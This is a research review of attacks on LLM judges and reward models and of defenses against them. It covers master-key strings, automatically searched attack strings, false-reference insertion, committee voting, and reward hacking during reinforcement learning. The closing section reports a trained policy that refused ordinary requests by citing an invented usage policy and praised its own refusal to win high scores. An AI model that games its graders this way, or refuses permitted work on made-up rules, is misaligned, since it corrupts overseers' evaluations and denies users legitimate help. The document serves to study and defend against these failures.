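A table in the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives the search attack a success rate of 42.1% with "all defenses combined". The figure comes from Maloyan and Namiot's earlier paper, where it is instead the share of attack texts that went undetected by three detectors used together: a perplexity check, a filter for suspicious phrases and a trained classifier.

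A text that gets past the detectors still has to fool the judge. The search succeeded against the five judges 58.6% of the time on average. If fooling the judge were independent of evading the detectors, which had a 42.1% success rate, both would happen in about 25% of attempts (0.421 × 0.586 ≈ 0.25). Depending on how the two are related, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 42.1%.

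The new label affects the thesis's comparison of defenses. The table lists the 42.1% beside real attack success rates against committees, including 26.8% for a committee of five models, and Maloyan concludes that committees are the most effective defense. If the detectors' real figure is about 25%, they stop this attack about as well as the five-model committee. Maloyan and Namiot do not report how many ordinary answers the detectors would reject, which an operator would also need to know before choosing between detectors and committees.

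The paper and the thesis also differ on whether the search took the detectors into account. In the paper, the search favors texts that seem likely to escape detection, as estimated roughly from their perplexity and keywords. That would make it partly adaptive to the perplexity check and the phrase filter. In the thesis, it favors texts that stay close in meaning to the original, which has little to do with any of the detectors. In both descriptions, the search never queried the detectors, and no part of it targeted the trained classifier.

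### Committees

To beat a committee, an attack usually has to fool most of its judges. Maloyan and Namiot used the committee's majority verdict or median score. The table shows how often their search attack succeeded.

| Judge or committee | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three models | 39.4% |
| Five models | 26.8% |
| Seven models | 19.3% |

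Maloyan's thesis describes this as a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points, but that is relative to Gemma-3-4B, the weakest judge. An operator who can run a committee could also use the strongest judge, Claude 3 Opus, alone. A committee of three models is only 3.5 points better than Claude 3 Opus, which is within the margin of error. A committee of seven is 23.6 points better but takes about seven times the computation.

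The committee's rules may also account for some of the gain. Maloyan and Namiot required at least 60% agreement for a decision. In a committee of seven, a four-to-three vote is only 57%, so an attack that won four votes would leave the committee without a decision. They do not report how often the committee failed to reach a decision, with or without an attack. An operator would have to send the undecided answers to a person.

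The search tuned each text to one model, so the committees in these experiments tested whether the attack transferred to other models. Maloyan suggests that the text fooled only some of the other members, so the rest could outvote them. Other results in the paper support this explanation, since attacks tuned on a model with public weights succeeded only 35.2% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

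The mathematics of majority votes shows how much depends on this. Suppose each of five judges has the same chance p of being fooled, independently of the others. The chance that an attack fools at least three of them is

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 35%, a typical rate for a transferred attack on the stronger judges, the committee fails about 24% of the time. If p is 60%, it fails about 68% of the time, more often than a single judge. A committee therefore helps only if the attacker cannot find a text that works on most of its members.

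An attacker who knows which models are on the committee could search for a text that fools it by scoring each candidate on every model. With seven judges, 1,000 candidates would take 7,000 queries, which is still a modest number. This would be harder than fooling one model, since a change that works on one judge may fail on another. Maloyan and Namiot did not run this search, so their results show that a mixed committee resists an attack aimed at one model, but not whether it would resist an attack aimed at the whole committee.

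It is also unclear how different the committee members need to be. The 2025 paper reports that committees of models from several families did significantly better than committees of models from one family. In the thesis, Maloyan calls this result preliminary and says measuring the effect requires a separate study.

### Grading against a false answer

Some judges have a reference answer to compare with the candidate's. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, use this to detect what they call blind attacks, in which the attacker does not know the right answer and makes the judge ignore it. For a question q, a submitted answer x and any two reference answers a₁ and a₂, a blind attack satisfies

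P(judge accepts x | q, a₁) = P(judge accepts x | q, a₂)

Their defense grades an answer twice, first against the true reference and then against a deliberately false one. If the question is which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, the answer "Salt Lake City" should pass against the reference "Salt Lake City" and fail against "Penguin". If an answer passes both times, the judge has probably ignored the reference, and the system reports an attack. An answer that fails the first grading is wrong, so only accepted answers need the second.

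Liu and colleagues tested seven judges on 600 questions from six public datasets. Their attack reworded the question and submitted it as the answer. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reworded question and how often the system flagged correct answers as attacks.

| Judge | Attack accepted, one grading | Attack accepted, two gradings | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
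| o1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 21.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-12B | 80.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 44.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 5.5% | 62.5% |

The second grading worked very well with the three strongest judges. With Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged most of the correct answers as attacks. That model was already a poor judge, since it accepted 502 of 600 ordinary wrong answers in the first grading.

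The wording of the two prompts explains much of this success. The first prompt tells the judge to accept an input that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question does. The more capable judges may have accepted reworded questions so often because they followed this instruction. The second prompt repeats the instruction and adds that it applies even to a paraphrase. The templates are therefore partly responsible for both the weakness and its detection. In a fairer baseline, the first prompt would tell the judge to accept only answers that match the reference.

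The attack was static, and the second prompt almost names it. Liu and colleagues call it a baseline and recommend testing more complex attacks. They did not test an attacker who knows about the second grading.

Such an attacker doesn't know the true answer but needs a text that passes against the true reference and fails against the false one. The false references in this study make that easier than it should be, because "Penguin" is obviously not a city. The attacker could try to make the judge accept the text only when the reference plausibly answers the question. The two prompts are also worded differently, so the attacker could try to make the judge respond differently to each.

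A simpler attack, which needs no hidden instructions, would be to list every city that seems possible. A lenient judge might accept the list when the reference is "Salt Lake City", which it contains, and reject it when the reference is "Penguin". Because the verdict would then depend on the reference, the list would not be a blind attack by Liu and colleagues' definition, and their rule would classify it as correct.

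Using the same wording in both prompts and choosing believable false references would make these attacks harder. If the false reference is "Denver", a judge that accepts a list containing both cities would accept it against both references, which would expose the attack. Liu and colleagues suggest using several false references, though their aim is to avoid false alarms when one happens to resemble the true answer. These measures don't help with open-ended tasks such as those in AlpacaEval, which have no single right answer to replace.

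## Can a judge be trained to resist an attacker who knows its training?

Unlike filters, prompt wording and committees, training changes the judge model itself. Nasr and colleagues broke three trained defenses for other uses of language models in almost every case, which is a reason to doubt judges trained to resist attacks too. Master-RM, the best-known of these judges, has resisted attacks better than those results suggest, although the strongest attack in the published tests was developed on other models.

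### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference answer and reply yes or no. They noticed a weakness when a reinforcement-learning run collapsed and the judge kept rewarding answers of only a few introductory words. They then chose ten "master keys", texts that contain no answer. Four are a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six are short phrases that announce a solution without giving one, three in English and three in other languages.

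In the tests, each master key replaced the whole answer, so a sound judge would reject every answer. The questions came from five datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school mathematics), AIME (competition problems) and two collections of general questions.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst key and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
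| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM, 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Other groups had fine-tuned Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM to compare answers with references. Zhao's team trained Master-RM, a hardened judge, in response to the attack.

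The team also tried two remedies that need no training. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate on Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it on Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the template, so that the judge sees only the answer and the reference, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On one of the general collections, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to grade such answers.

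### How Master-RM learned to reject them

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM's training set from 160,000 graded answers that an earlier project had released, with verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of these examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution for each question, and kept only the first sentence, which usually repeats what the problem asks for and solves nothing. They labeled all 20,000 sentences "no" and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined set. None of the ten master keys appears in the training data, so the low error rates reflect some generalization to unseen text.

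Three models in the table share the same 7-billion-parameter base, so comparing them shows where the resistance came from. The base model's average rate is 12.6%. The rate falls to 1.1% for Multi-sub RM, which was fine-tuned on the 160,000 ordinary examples, and to 0.1% for Master-RM, which was also trained on the 20,000 fragments. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples therefore accounts for most of the improvement, even though their labels came from a model that accepts master keys two thirds of the time.

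The team found no sign that the added "no" examples made Master-RM too strict. On 500 answers graded by people, the smaller Master-RM had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.90, and Multi-sub RM had 0.91. On the hard part of VerifyBench, a public test set for such judges, Master-RM was right 84.4% of the time and Multi-sub RM 82.5%.

The robustness figures still come from a static attack, because the ten keys predate Master-RM. The ten keys are also a small sample of the phrases that might work. When the team looked for phrases close in meaning to the keys, one of those phrases fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the GSM8K questions.

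### The verdict as a difference between two scores

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) replaced the hand-picked keys with an automatic search. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and NeurIPS accepted the latest version for 2026. Its first author, Tung-Ling Li, is not the Li who led the RobustJudge study.

Before a language model writes its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. When the template demands a bare verdict, only the scores of "Yes" and "No" matter, and the verdict depends on the difference between them:

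F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge replies "No" if F is above zero and "Yes" if F is below zero. If "No" scores 14.2 and "Yes" scores 12.9, F is 1.3 and the judge rejects the answer. Text that raises the score of "Yes" by 1.5 lowers F to −0.2 and reverses the verdict.

Both scores come from the same list of numbers, h, in which the model has condensed everything it has read so far. In Qwen2.5-7B this list has 3,584 entries. Each score is a weighted sum of them, so F is one too:

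F = (w_No − w_Yes) · h + b

Here w_No and w_Yes are fixed lists of weights and b is a constant. An attacker only has to move h far enough in one direction, and text can do that without resembling a solution. In three models, Li and colleagues found that successful attack strings shift h this way on average. They examined only strings that had already worked, so they treat this as a description of successful attacks, not an explanation of them.

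The search program uses the model's predictions to find short texts that are likely to appear where an answer belongs. It tries them as answers and keeps those that push F below zero on the most questions. This requires access to the judge's scores, but it takes less than an hour on one GPU for each judge and dataset.

The model assigns these strings a high probability, so their perplexity is low, roughly between 1 and 100. Strings from a gradient-based search had perplexities of a million or more. A perplexity filter would therefore have difficulty catching the new strings. A policy might also produce them by chance during training, which is the threat the paper addresses.

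### Six general-purpose judges

Li and colleagues searched six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets, giving 24 judge-dataset combinations. In a replacement test, they counted a question as a failure if at least one string in the pool turned a correct "no" into a "yes". The false-positive rate was above 90% in 22 combinations, and 69.3% and 79.5% in the other two.

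This is a worst-case count, so the rate rises with the number of strings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the full pool of 936 strings reached 99.85% on MATH. The string that had worked most often during the search reached 32.7% alone, and the top ten together reached 61.5%. Zhao's ten hand-picked master keys did better than those ten, reaching 68.0% with the same judge and dataset, so the search's advantage came from its hundreds of additional strings.

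### Master-RM against the new strings

The team then transferred the attack to four specialized judges, using the strings it had found on the general-purpose models. The table gives the false-positive rate for the new strings on each dataset, and the highest rate that Zhao's ten master keys reached on any of the four judges in the same study.

| Judge | Master keys, highest | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | General questions |
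|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 0.34% | 96.46% | 99.41% | 99.79% | 49.47% |
| General-Verifier | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 3.77% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.63% | 2.25% | 10.77% | 9.18% | 2.48% |
| Master-RM | 0.02% | 2.25% | 9.63% | 8.86% | 2.33% |

Master-RM's error rate on MATH rose from 0.00% to 9.63%, its worst result. The original claim of near-zero error therefore doesn't extend to every string. But Master-RM still rejected every attack answer in a large pool on more than 90% of the questions, while most general-purpose judges failed almost completely.

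Multi-sub RM, which never saw the 20,000 fragments, did nearly as well, staying within about one percentage point of the other judge on every dataset. Training on the fragments had clearly helped against master keys, but it seems to have added little protection against the new strings. Training on many ordinary right and wrong answers may be the more important defense, though two models are too few to be sure.

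A replacement test is severe in one way, because a real answer usually contains some attempt at a solution. Li and colleagues therefore also ran an append-only test, in which they put a wrong answer into an ordinary sentence and added one string at the end. Without the string, the judges accepted these wrong answers at most 2% of the time.

| Judge | False-positive rate, append-only |
|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 58.1% |
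| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% |
| Master-RM | 0.0% |

The string has much less effect when it follows a visible wrong answer. Qwen3-30B failed on all or nearly all questions in the replacement test, but on fewer than a quarter in this test. Master-RM accepted none of 200 wrong answers, though with a sample of that size its true acceptance rate could be as high as about 2%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic reward systems, therefore treats the replacement figures as an upper bound.

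The replacement test is relevant to a leaderboard with no other checks, while the append-only test suits a setting where something else forces the entrant to submit a plausible attempt. Neither test included a search for strings that fool Master-RM itself, so its resistance to an attacker who knows its training has not been measured.

### Two low scores that depended on the attack

Omni-Judge shows that a judge can resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. In the AdvJudge-Zero study, the ten master keys fooled it on at most 0.34% of questions in any dataset, so a tester with only those keys would have ranked it beside Master-RM. The new strings fooled it on more than 96% of questions in all three mathematics datasets. Many of the effective strings imitate the markers that separate conversation turns, which none of the master keys do.

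General-Verifier looked even safer, since the new strings fooled it at most 3.77% of the time. The team suspected that the attack might not suit this judge, so they wrote ten texts of another kind. Each text ends the candidate's answer and inserts a false reference answer that agrees with it, much as the null model inserts a false comparison. At least one of the ten worked on 32 of 100 MATH questions, while the judge still accepted 99% of right answers. The success rate on GSM8K was only 1%.

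The two papers also disagree about the master keys. Zhao and colleagues measured rates of up to 54.1% on Omni-Judge and 87.0% on General-Verifier, where Li's team found rates near zero. The way the verdict is read may explain the difference. Li's team checked that the first token carries the verdict on general-purpose judges, but the templates for Omni-Judge and General-Verifier make them output other text first. If Zhao's figures are right, neither judge was robust to begin with, and the jump in Omni-Judge's error rate is smaller than it appears.

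A similar pattern appears in models that score each step of a solution. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that stylistic changes moved these models' scores by less than 0.1, but gradient-based attacks raised the scores of invalid solutions. Testing only stylistic changes would have made the models seem stable.

### Hardening with the new strings

Li and colleagues also used their attack strings to train judges. For each judge, they built 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in casual wording, labeled "yes". The other half, labeled "no", were attack strings alone, attack strings inside an ordinary sentence, and plausible wrong answers. They fine-tuned the judges with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained each judge on strings from its own model family, then tested it on unseen strings from other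 families.

This worked well on Qwen3-30B, where the rate on unseen strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, even though the training program picked its strings at random from the pool. The same recipe failed on Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama. After hardening, Omni-Judge rejected every string in the training pool, but its rate on unseen strings went from 30.4% to 32.3%.

The hardened Omni-Judge failed because its training rarely included strings that imitate the heading above the reference answer. On the general questions, 99% of the successful attacks used such strings, but only two of the 265 training strings were of this kind, so random sampling picked them less than 1% of the time. The team then sorted the training strings into nine classes by the type of marker or phrase in each and gave every class an equal share of the training examples, which lowered the rate on unseen strings to 10.0%.

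The improvement from 32.3% to 10.0% is therefore a comparison between two ways of hardening the judge. Against the undefended Omni-Judge, the better recipe removed about two thirds of the failures. Other recipes gave very different results:

| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | Rate on the training pool | Rate on unseen strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| All 265, picked at random | 0.0% | 32.3% |
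| All 265, equal share per class | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Ten, spread over the classes | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| Fifty, spread over the classes | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| Ten that had worked most often | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Zhao's ten master keys | 0.5% | 15.0% |

Every hardened version performs almost perfectly on the training pool, but two of them accept the attack answer on almost every question when the strings are new. Those two are more than three times as vulnerable as the unhardened judge. Li and colleagues attribute the fifty-string result to a pool still dominated by two classes, and the same experiment on Multi-sub RM showed no such collapse. They trained each variant only once, so chance may also have contributed. The ten-string version did better than the main recipe, but an operator who chose it for that reason would be using the test results to pick the defense.

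The effect on ordinary grading is less certain than the reported figures suggest. The hardened judges accepted at least 99.9% of right answers, but these were reference answers preceded by a short introductory phrase, as in training. Zhao's comparison with human grades is a better check of accuracy on ordinary answers. A hardened Omni-Judge also accepted only 9 of 11,400 wrong MATH answers that contained no attack string, so it had not simply learned to reject known strings and approve the rest.

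Cleaning the input might protect Omni-Judge as much as hardening does. Removing every unseen string that contained a special marker, a role label or a word such as "answer" or "yes" cut Omni-Judge's rate from 30.4% to 1.4% without any training. An operator could not delete all those words from real answers, so this test helps show which strings fool the judge but is not a working defense. The same removal lowered Qwen3-30B's rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday interjection made that judge accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

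### Searching the hardened judges again

To test whether the hardening covered only the strings already found, Li and colleagues repeated the search on two general-purpose models with a different random selection of questions and found 3,954 new strings. The better version of Omni-Judge had a false-positive rate of 12.3% on them, close to its earlier 10.0%. The hardened Qwen3-30B went from 0.4% to 10.3%, and the hardened Multi-sub RM from 0.5% to 8.8%. Any judge will show more failures on a larger pool, so the pool's size may explain part of these increases. The team gives no rates for the undefended judges on the new strings, so we can't calculate how much the hardening helped.

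The most ambitious claim is that the hardened judges resist an adaptive attacker. The team ran the search on these judges and found no successes in 50 attempts on Omni-Judge or in 807 on Qwen3-30B. The attack adapted to the defense only by drawing its candidate strings from the hardened model. It otherwise used the same search that had produced the training data, and a judge trained on a search's output should resist that search.

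The zero for Omni-Judge is weak evidence that the defense works, because the search had hardly worked on this judge before hardening either. It produced 526 strings that got a "yes", but 491 of them contained the right answer to one of the test questions, so there was reason to accept them. Each of the remaining 35 worked on only one question. Yet strings from other models fooled the same undefended judge on up to 99.8% of questions. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack that fails on the undefended model cannot show that the defense works.

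The result on Qwen3-30B is better evidence, since the search had reached 100% on that judge in all four datasets before hardening. Training removed the weaknesses that the search could find. But the 3,954 strings from other models still fooled the hardened judge on about one question in ten, so the repeated search missed some remaining weaknesses.

A third judge, Multi-sub RM, did fail the repeated search, in 18 of 685 attempts. Fifteen of the 18 strings inserted a false reference answer, the type of attack that had worked on General-Verifier. Of the other three, one was a correct answer and two exploited ordinary grading mistakes. Li and colleagues exclude the fifteen, which lowers the failure rate from 2.6% to 0.4%, because they treat them as a separate class of attack that an operator should handle by cleaning the input. Excluding them is reasonable when studying one mechanism, but an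 attacker who knows that the hardening doesn't cover false references would start with those. A stronger test would begin with a hand-written false reference or comparison and tune it on the hardened judge by random search, the method used to build the null model.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Master-RM and the hardened Omni-Judge were each trained on a fixed collection of attacks, while the adversarial training that survived Athalye's retests on images used new attacks throughout training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies part of this approach to reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score answers numerically.

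Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The difficulty is to recognize a successful attack automatically, since a high score may simply mean a good answer. Adv-RM uses a second reward model as a check. For a prompt x and an answer y, the attacker receives

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

R₁ is the score from the target model and R₂ is the score from the second model. The threshold T(x) is the average score of ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant C ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker gains most from answers that get a high score from the target and a very low score from the second model.

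The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators confirmed that it made the model prefer a worse answer in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron 340B. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. Each model had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another tolerated nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded answers without punctuation.

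As a defense, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 attack answers with ordinary ones, marked the ordinary answer as better in each pair, and trained a new reward model on these pairs and the usual data. They then trained a new attacker against the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. The defense did not reduce ordinary accuracy, which was 84.0% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for normal training. This took 672 GPU hours, three times as much as ordinary training of the reward model and policy.

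This is stronger evidence than a test on old attacks, because each new attacker targeted the hardened model. But the team used the same attack method for both training and testing, and acknowledges that this method can't find an answer that both reward models overrate. The attack answers also weren't very diverse, which the team suspects is why adding more than about 1,000 of them made the resulting policies worse.

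*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that explores text Adv-RM's attacker rarely produces. Like Adv-RM, it trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, but a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary turns that model's ordinary sentences into gibberish before the reward model scores them. Training favors whatever gibberish scores well and requires only the reward model's scores.

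The main target was a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. With one kind of scrambling, 97.6% of the attack answers scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and with another, all 800 did. The attack answers averaged 33.6 and 43.8 respectively, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answer, so the model rewards particular patterns that the search discovered rather than gibberish in general.

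Zhang and colleagues attacked two standard Skywork models, not the ones Bukharin's team had hardened, so their results don't refute Adv-RM. They did show that a reward model can have severe weaknesses to text that an attacker confined to natural language would seldom write. Two rounds of training against such an attacker don't show whether a model has those weaknesses. A perplexity filter might catch the gibberish, so that the hardened model only has to resist fluent attacks, but the combination would need its own adaptive test, in which an attacker searches for text that gets past both.

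## What happens when the attacker is the model being trained?

When an LLM judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge without anyone designing an attack. Training makes highly graded answers more likely, including worthless ones that the judge wrongly accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Training a model against a defended judge amounts to an adaptive attack because the rewards come from that judge. If an operator puts a filter in front of the judge, blocked text gets no reward, and training shifts the model towards text that passes, even if the model has no description of the filter. Training doesn't test a defense outside this loop, such as a detector that the operator runs only on the finished model.

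### One update

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method that compares several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

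Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question that is too hard for it. Seven are honest attempts that fail. The eighth only says that a solution will follow, which the policy does 1% of the time. The judge accepts the eighth answer and rejects the other seven. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the eighth answer has an advantage of 2.47 and each honest attempt has −0.35.

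The size of the change depends on the training settings. In a simplified update, the program multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(0.5·A) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The announcement's weight becomes 0.01 × 3.45 ≈ 0.034, and the honest attempts' weight becomes 0.99 × 0.84 ≈ 0.83. After rescaling, the policy writes the announcement 4% of the time. The chance that the next group of eight contains at least one announcement rises from 8% to 28%. Two more such updates would raise the announcement's share to 15% and then 41%. Real updates are much smaller, but a training run has hundreds of them.

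The same mistake matters less on an easy question. If six of the other seven answers are right, the announcement's advantage is only 0.35. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested this with a small policy first fine-tuned to occasionally write 14 kinds of worthless answer. At least one kind took hold in 12 of 21 training runs on hard problems, and in none of 12 runs on easy ones.

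### How a policy differs from a human attacker

A policy in training gets only rewards, whereas a person can study the judge template and work out how to fake it. But the policy gets many rewards. Each of Lyu's runs submitted 76,800 answers, while the search behind the null model used 3,840 judgments on AlpacaEval.

Training also explores only the answers a policy is likely to generate. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their policy before the fine-tuning, and only 19 belonged to any of the 14 kinds. In control runs without the planted answers, none of these kinds took hold within 300 training steps.

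The team combined the two factors into a measure called exposure:

exposure = N · p · f

A given kind of wrong answer earns about N × p × f rewards per training step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of them that are of that kind, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for that kind. With 256 answers per step, a kind that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while a kind that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one.

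In all 12 runs where a worthless kind of answer took hold, the first kind to do so had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of them, so the policy doesn't always exploit the judge's worst mistake first. Exposure doesn't predict what happens later, because once one kind has spread, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. What the policy is likely to write also changes during training, so text that was very unlikely at the start can become common.

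### The run that collapsed

A failed training run led Zhao and colleagues to discover their master keys. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, generated four answers to each of 30,000 questions, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B compared them with reference answers. During the run, the policy's answers shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens.

The team then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only a two-word reasoning heading with no reasoning after it, and for another 3% it wrote only a single sentence introducing a step-by-step solution. The judge accepted about 90% of these answers.

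The collapse happened even though the judge had ten times as many parameters as the policy and could see the right answer to every question. A mild KL penalty, which discourages a policy from drifting away from the original model, did not prevent it either. This was one run, and the team also shows a run that did not collapse, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

### Training against a hardened judge

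Li and colleagues, who built AdvJudge-Zero, measured how often a model being trained attacks its judge, with and without a hardened judge. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, and gave it no attack strings. Each run had 500 steps and used 500 problems from either MATH or GSM8K. The trained model wrote 8,000 answers in total.

They ran each condition ten times with different random seeds. They counted an accepted answer as a false positive if it failed a separate check against the reference answer, and a run as collapsed if it had at least 200 false positives.

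| | MATH, unhardened | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, unhardened | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted answers that were right | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| True accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The medians are more informative than the means, especially on GSM8K, where one run produced 5,629 of the 6,654 false positives.

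True accuracy improved less than the false positives did. The accuracy check is also rough, since it looks for the reference answer anywhere in the text or for a matching number. A wrong solution that contains the right number would pass, and a right answer in an unusual form could fail. The team uses the accuracy figures only to indicate the direction of change.

Even with the hardened judge, the policy's answers shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end of two of the ten MATH runs, compared with five of ten with the unhardened judge. One GSM8K run with the hardened judge ended with answers averaging zero words, even though the judge had wrongly accepted only 68 answers during the run.

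Li and colleagues argue that the policies converged on the weaknesses their search had found. Some policies wrote text that imitates the markers between conversation turns, as many of the search's strings do. But 88% of the false positives with the unhardened judge were completely empty answers. The hardened judge rejected nearly all of these, but a one-line rule against empty answers would have done so too, and the study doesn't include that comparison. Without the empty answers, about 1,600 false positives remain for the unhardened judge over its 20 runs, and about 610 for the hardened one. Hardening still helps by this count, but much less than the means suggest. The count is only a rough guide, because a policy that earned nothing for empty answers would have learned something else.

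### What ten runs can show

On MATH, five of ten runs collapsed with the unhardened judge and none of ten with the hardened one. If hardening made no difference, all five collapses would occur with the unhardened judge about 1.6% of the time. On GSM8K, all three collapses occurred with the unhardened judge, which would happen by chance 10.5% of the time, so the GSM8K counts alone are weak evidence that hardening made a difference.

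Li and colleagues used a stronger test that compares the number of false positives in each of ten unhardened runs with the number in each of ten hardened runs. The unhardened run had more false positives in about 97 of the 100 pairs on MATH and 94 on GSM8K. Differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments, so hardening almost certainly reduced reward hacking in this setup.

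Ten runs without a collapse are weak evidence that collapses can't happen. If each run had a 26% chance of collapsing, all ten would still avoid it about 5% of the time. The ten runs in each condition also used the same policy model, judge and problems and differed only in their random seeds, so more seeds would not show what attacks another policy model would find.

### Two judges that changed places

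Three further experiments by the same team show how much depends on the policy and the judge.

Three runs on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the unhardened judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. All three counts were below the threshold for collapse, and 85% of the accepted answers were correct. The larger policy solved more problems, so the judge's mistakes could add less to its reward, but reward hacking persisted. The paper reports no runs of this policy with the hardened judge.

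General-Verifier had looked the safest of the specialized judges against transferred attack strings. When it supplied the rewards for training, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each were false positives. This judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When an answer broke off early or contained no result, the judge filled in a result itself and then approved the answer, a weakness the attack strings had not tested.

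By contrast, the small policy did not exploit Omni-Judge in training, even without hardening, although the same strings had fooled that judge easily. The policy never wrote the conversation markers that fool Omni-Judge, and the judge rejected its empty and wrong answers. Because training did not collapse, the experiment could not show whether hardening Omni-Judge helps in training.

### Judges that reason

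A judge that thinks at length before grading might seem harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on open-ended requests, which have no reference answer. (Yixin Liu, who led this study, is not the Liu who led the work on grading against a false answer.)

The team used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard for scoring answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning before scoring. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. In the longest runs, a policy submitted more than a million answers.

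Policies trained with non-reasoning judges soon got nearly perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. For policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the team read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that a model based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented usage policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, marked the end of its answer, and added a favorable review of its own refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 answers the team inspected. In one published example, gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal 9 out of 9 after reasoning that it followed the policy and finding nothing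 adversarial.

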